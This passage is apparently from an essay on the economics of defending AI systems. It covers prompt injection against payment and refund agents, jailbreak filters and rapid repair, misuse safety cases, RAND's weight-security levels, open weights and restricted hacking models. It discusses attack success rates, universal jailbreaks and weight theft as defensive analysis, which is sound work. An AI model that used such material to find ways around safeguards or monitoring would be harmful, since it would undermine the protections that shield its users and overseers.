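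A trick that works every time would spread, and if 10,000 customers used it, the shop would lose $500,000. The shop therefore also needs a daily cap on the total, such as $5,000, after which requests go to staff. If staff fix the problem within two days, the shop loses about $10,000. With both caps in place, making attacks harder is enough, and the shop can rely on ordinary filters and monitoring.

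An agent that pays suppliers needs more than filters. An attacker who redirects one invoice might get $200,000, and the bank may not be able to recover it. If each hostile email costs the attacker $1, filters alone make the attack unprofitable only when fewer than one email in 200,000 succeeds. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, about one in 200 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. The comparison is rough because the competitors could read the agent's conversation, but that success rate is 1,000 times the break-even rate, which leaves plenty of room for error.

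The company should instead let the agent pay only accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone, and have the payment software enforce the list. An email with injected instructions might still make the agent overpay a real supplier, but the company can ask for that money back. An attacker would have to deceive a person to get a new account onto the list, so a second employee should check each addition. A one-day delay on large payments would also give staff time to cancel a bad one.

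There is no comparable rule for a model that could help make a biological weapon. The harm comes from what the model writes, and a user can combine several answers that look harmless. Nobody can undo an epidemic, and a jailbreak that one expert finds will work for everyone who learns it. Making attacks harder deters only some attackers, so if the developer can't show that the remaining risk is low, it should withhold the model from the public. David C similarly says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection may not be a good use for a language model.

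### What each defence changes

An attacker who makes n attempts can expect a profit of

sG − nc − qF

where s is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, G is the gain from success, c is the cost of an attempt, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Each defence acts on a different part of this sum, or on the defender's loss.

| Defence | What it changes | Where it falls short |
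|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions | Eliminates the gain from that action | Users lose the function too |
| Fixed checks on actions | Eliminate or cap the gain, whatever the model does | Attackers can still misuse permitted actions or make the model write something false |
| Limits on retries and accounts | Lower n or raise c | Attackers may have many accounts or a downloaded copy |
| Monitoring and fast repair | Lower n, raise q and shorten the life of a working attack | Some harm takes only minutes |
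| Better filters | Lower the success rate per attempt, and so s | Attackers adapt |
| Recovery | Reduces the defender's loss and sometimes G | Nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Legal penalties | Raise F | Some attackers are anonymous or out of reach |

If an attacker has 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, a filter that halves the chance per attempt still leaves a 39% chance of a break-in, while a limit of ten attempts leaves under 10%. A fixed check reduces that chance to zero for the action it blocks. Permissions and fixed checks should therefore come first wherever the harm is an action that software can block. Limits on attempts should usually come next, because they cost little and make every filter more effective.

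Penalties work best against small crimes by people who are easy to identify. A 1% chance of a $100,000 fine adds $1,000 to the expected cost of an attack. That would deter nearly anyone from stealing a $50 refund but hardly anyone from stealing $200,000. Fast recovery can also deter attackers. If a company can restore its files from backups within a day, it has little reason to pay a criminal who locks them.

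### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing it once

For models whose output is itself dangerous, the developer has to rely mostly on filters, monitoring and repair. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer can block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing one example. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each of six known jailbreak strategies, aimed at other forbidden requests, then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless requests.

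Averaged over three models, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for attacks using altered versions of them. The filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. Writing more imitations of each example greatly improved the defence, so a developer can make a better repair by using more computing power.

These results are encouraging, but the altered versions were fixed in advance. Nobody studied the repaired filter and designed an attack to beat it, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. If a developer takes 60 days to discover a jailbreak and one day to block it, attackers have 61 days to use it, so a faster repair would hardly help.

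How much those 61 days matter depends on how long the attacker needs an attack to keep working. A thief needs only the minute it takes to send one payment, but someone who needs a model's help for months has to find a new jailbreak after every repair. Fast repair therefore helps far more against long projects than against quick thefts.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A developer can use this difference to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument has five steps:

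1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers. The developer records how long they take and scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer).
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker. A separate team measures this by trying to get new accounts past identity checks.
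4. A model of attackers' behaviour converts the extra time into expected harm per year.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold, keeps testing after release, and corrects any dangerous change within a month.

The calculation in the fourth step is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

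Suppose 20 people try each year. Half give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 40. The safeguards force users to spend three weeks evading them for every week of useful work, so users get as much done in 40 weeks with the protected assistant as in 10 weeks with an unprotected one.

| Situation | Chance of success in 10 weeks | Chance of success in 40 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
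| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

In this invented example, the unprotected assistant adds 0.7 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.1. If every attacker gave up after 10 weeks, the safeguards would remove all of the added risk. The same hours of red-team effort can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on how patient attackers are.

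Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to do the work. A developer that responds within a month would be fast enough. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford.

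This is a much better use of red-team results than reporting hours alone, because the developer has to state how much delay is enough. But experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed, and there is little data on any of these. If 200 people try each year instead of 20, the protected assistant adds one success a year instead of one every ten years. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen too fast for the developer to respond.

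Measurements of attack effort can also go out of date quickly. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic reports comparing an automated red-teaming system with people who had tried to beat its biological weapons classifiers for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months. Novices don't have this system, but if they get something similar, a safety case based on human testers' hours will overestimate the protection.

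The argument also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Somebody who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can remove the safeguards, so the safety case depends on how well the company protects its computers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, ranked protection for model weights by the attacker it should withstand. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Experts rated how feasible each is for five classes of attacker, and RAND matched each class with a security level (SL).

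| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
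| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit the resources listed in the third row, because they have less money but much better access. Even SL5, the highest level, comes without a guarantee, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations at that level. The leading states can also run more than 100 SL4-type operations each year. If a company's defences stopped 95% of them, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded.

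The budgets can be mistaken for the price of a break-in. RAND warns that the cost of developing an attack can mislead, because states build tools once and use them many times. If a state pays $500,000 for an unknown browser flaw and uses it in 50 operations, the flaw costs $10,000 per operation. A state that already has the tools may therefore spend little to get past a defence that looks too expensive for one thief to beat.

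In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements rather than audits. If they are right, these companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

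Reaching the top levels would change how the companies work. RAND's design for SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, and requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably need government help. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on physical security to match.

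Protecting the weights isn't enough if a rival can learn how to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the techniques behind AI models. A short conversation or a few lines of code can reveal such a technique. Experts rated several ways of obtaining one, including through exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. These routes need few resources because they rely on the defender's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes should come before expensive protection against states.

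It is harder to decide how far to go beyond SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that SL3 suited the models of its time because, without it, criminals could steal the weights and publish them. It says that real assurance would require SL5, but that a careful company shouldn't bear that burden alone while less careful rivals rush ahead. This concern about competition is reasonable, but staying at SL3 would leave the model just as vulnerable to a state. It is a better argument for holding all leading developers to a common requirement than for staying at SL3.

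### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, most of the defences in the table above no longer work. Attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing and try as often as they like on their own machines, with no provider watching. RAND estimated that running a stolen leading model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The weights of at least one leading model have already been published or stolen, and in 2023 a Meta language model leaked online.

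The developer can publish a repaired version but can't recall the old one. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99% of them replace it, 1,000 old copies remain, and an attacker needs only one. The developer therefore loses full control once it releases the model. Before release, it should test the model as an attacker would use it, without safeguards and with extra training in the dangerous field. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes companies doing this to find out how capable a model could become after release.

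Open weights are much less of a problem for the refund assistant because the payment software protects it. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the model until a trick works every time, but the software still limits each refund to $50 and the daily total to $5,000. The list of confirmed accounts protects the payments agent in the same way. A company that builds on an open model should therefore rely even more on fixed checks than one that uses a hosted model.

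For biological weapons, publishing the weights of a dangerous model removes the delay that the safety case depends on. Defenders can then only make misuse less likely to succeed or less damaging. Clymer and colleagues call this societal resilience, and give the cybersecurity example of using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Such measures can take years, so a developer planning to release a model next month can't count on them.

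One company's restraint also has a limited effect, since attackers can turn to a less protected model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The grades cover much more than protection against misuse, but they show that weak practices aren't confined to one country's companies.

### Restricted access to models that can hack

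In 2026, developers began limiting access to their models' strongest hacking abilities to selected users. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Cyber for vetted defenders. The model has extra training in hacking and fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 Cyber followed three weeks later. It is more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says it is not meant to be much more capable.

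Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* points out that such models could help smaller states and other groups that lack skilled teams. Restricted access keeps most of them out. It also lets the provider watch how customers use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it, which is impossible with published weights.

The weak point is the number of people who have access. On the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance per year of such a lapse, at least one lapse would occur in about 40% of years. A lapse like this does less damage than stolen weights because the provider can close the account, but only after somebody notices.

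Restricting access to the model also keeps out many defenders. A small hospital needs to find flaws in its software as much as a large bank does, but is less likely to get access. Providers can reduce this problem by searching widely used software for flaws themselves and sending the repairs to everyone. Restricting access makes the most sense as a temporary measure, while the owners of important software repair the flaws that the model finds.

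### Whether talk of cost excuses weak products

If every AI system can be broken with enough resources, a vendor can describe any weakness as an unavoidable residual risk. FAR.AI's tests provide good evidence for this worry. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak at random differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class for which other developers already use defences, and that some of the components could be found in about fifteen minutes of searching. It concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

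As a remedy, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already run. A vendor that falls short of it can't use the mathematical limits of language models as an excuse. This seems the right answer to the worry, because it distinguishes attacks that the vendor didn't pay to stop from those that nobody can stop.

Promising a guarantee can itself do harm. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Suppose the company with the payments agent trusts such a product and drops its list of confirmed accounts. Even if the product blocks 99% of attacks, the company is less safe than before, because one successful email can now cost it $200,000. Anthropic claims less for its own safeguards, saying it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

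A vendor can be both honest and specific about how hard its product is to attack. It could guarantee that no email can make its agent pay an account outside the confirmed list, and state that the guarantee assumes the payment software works and employees check each new account. For jailbreaks, it could publish how many hours its testers spent, what they knew about the defence, how often they succeeded and when the test took place. Buyers could then compare products and hold the vendor to its figures, which they can't do with a promise of "industry-leading protection".
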